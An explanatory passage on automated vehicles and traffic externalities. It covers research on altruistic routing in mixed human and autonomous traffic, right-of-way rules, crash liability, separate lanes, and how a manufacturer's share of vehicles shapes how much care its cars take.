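Altruists can also free up road space that selfish drivers then fill. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, model selfish human drivers sharing roads with automated cars that choose routes to minimise everyone's total travel time. The automated cars never increase that total when the road network consists of parallel links joined end to end. They have no effect if every route takes equally long when empty. In other networks, they can increase the total.

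In one of Yi and Wei's examples, total travel time rises until automated cars make up about 5% of traffic. One can work out why from their figures for each road. Trips at first take 13.9 units of time. An altruistic car moves to an empty direct road that takes 18.3, because this would save the other drivers more than the 4.4 it loses if they stayed on their routes. But they change routes to use the space it left, and they save slightly less than 4.4 in total. The average trip in this example lengthens by only about 0.1%.

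Yi and Wei also describe a proof by Brown and Marden that a rule for altruistic routing that ignores the network's layout can't help on some networks without doing harm on others. A manufacturer therefore can't choose one degree of altruism and expect it to work everywhere.

Automated cars can do better if they anticipate how human drivers will respond. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a stretch of motorway where cars joining and leaving must cross each other's paths. The automated cars move first and choose lanes to reduce total delay, taking into account that selfish drivers will adapt. Adding automated cars never increases the delay in this model, because the fleet can always choose the lanes that selfish drivers would have chosen. But the delay falls only when the share of automated cars passes certain thresholds, and stays the same in between. The paper cites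 an estimate that lane changes account for about 10% of crashes, so a fleet that reduced delay by changing lanes more often might cause more crashes.

An altruistic car also has to know how much it delays others. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* estimates this by running each simulated day again without the car and comparing everyone else's travel times. In a model of the town of Saint-Arnoult, ten of 111 vehicles learned routes this way. Six of them had shorter trips than when they learned selfishly, and four had longer ones. Total travel time fell from 27,494 seconds to 27,489, a drop much smaller than the spread of about 16 seconds between selfish runs. When the ten cars counted only the delay they caused one another, the total rose by about a second.

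The same method could in principle measure crash risk. But most trips involve no crash, so estimating how much danger one car adds would take far more simulation.

### Deciding who goes first

Right-of-way rules reduce losses even when each agent still counts only its own. In the earlier example of two robots that are certain to collide unless one waits, a rule that requires one to wait prevents every collision and halves their expected total loss, from 60 to 30. The rule hardly needs enforcement, because the robot that must wait would rather lose 30 by waiting than 100 in a collision, and the other loses nothing by going.

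However, a rule about who goes first doesn't determine how carefully each agent should move. If the law made the agent that must yield pay for every crash, the agent with priority would have no reason to take care. This is the case of full liability on one agent in the two-agent example, where the chance of a crash is 6% and the social cost is 16. The international rules for ships avoid this mistake by requiring a vessel with priority to act if the other vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone.

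Priority rules also create an externality in the form of delay. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness* includes a junction where cars on one road must yield to those on another. In a sample from one simulated day, two cars on the priority road delayed a third car by 21 and 9.6 seconds. The third car delayed one of them by only 1.2 seconds and the other not at all. A fixed rule doesn't account for whose time is more valuable, so some researchers would let agents bid for priority with credits such as karma.

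Giving people and automated cars separate lanes removes the question of who yields to whom. In Di and colleagues' model, this lowered social cost but also led the manufacturer to fit cheaper sensors, since its cars no longer met human drivers. The total crash rate was therefore higher than on shared roads until automated cars made up about 60% of traffic.

### One planner for everyone

A planner that controls every vehicle and counts every loss reaches the optimum by definition, as long as it knows everyone's costs and can compute the answer. Two companies whose robots share a corridor could come close by signing a contract that commits both to slow down. Strangers on a road can't do this, so they need a common authority or a common owner.

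Central control of only part of the traffic may add little. Yi and Wei compare altruistic cars that choose their own routes with a central controller that chooses for all of them. The two arrangements have the same equilibria if congestion never becomes milder as a road fills up. This is compatible with the finding that joint decisions help two robots in a corridor, who can't change sides gradually. Each car in Yi and Wei's model is a negligible part of the traffic, so a few cars changing routes can improve matters gradually.

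Common ownership makes a company count losses it would otherwise leave to others. In Di and colleagues' model, the only manufacturer pays the whole loss when two of its cars collide. If there were several manufacturers, each responsible for damage to its own cars, a company with a fraction *m* of the vehicles would also pay for the other car in a random collision with probability *m*. It would then take the same care as an agent that puts a weight of *m* on the other's cost.

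| Manufacturer's share of vehicles | Share of the loss it counts | Chance of a crash if every car takes the same care |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 6% |
| Half | 75% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 2% |

So a monopoly would make its cars careful enough around one another even without a liability rule. It would have no such reason to protect pedestrians and cyclists, and it could charge its customers whatever they were willing to pay.
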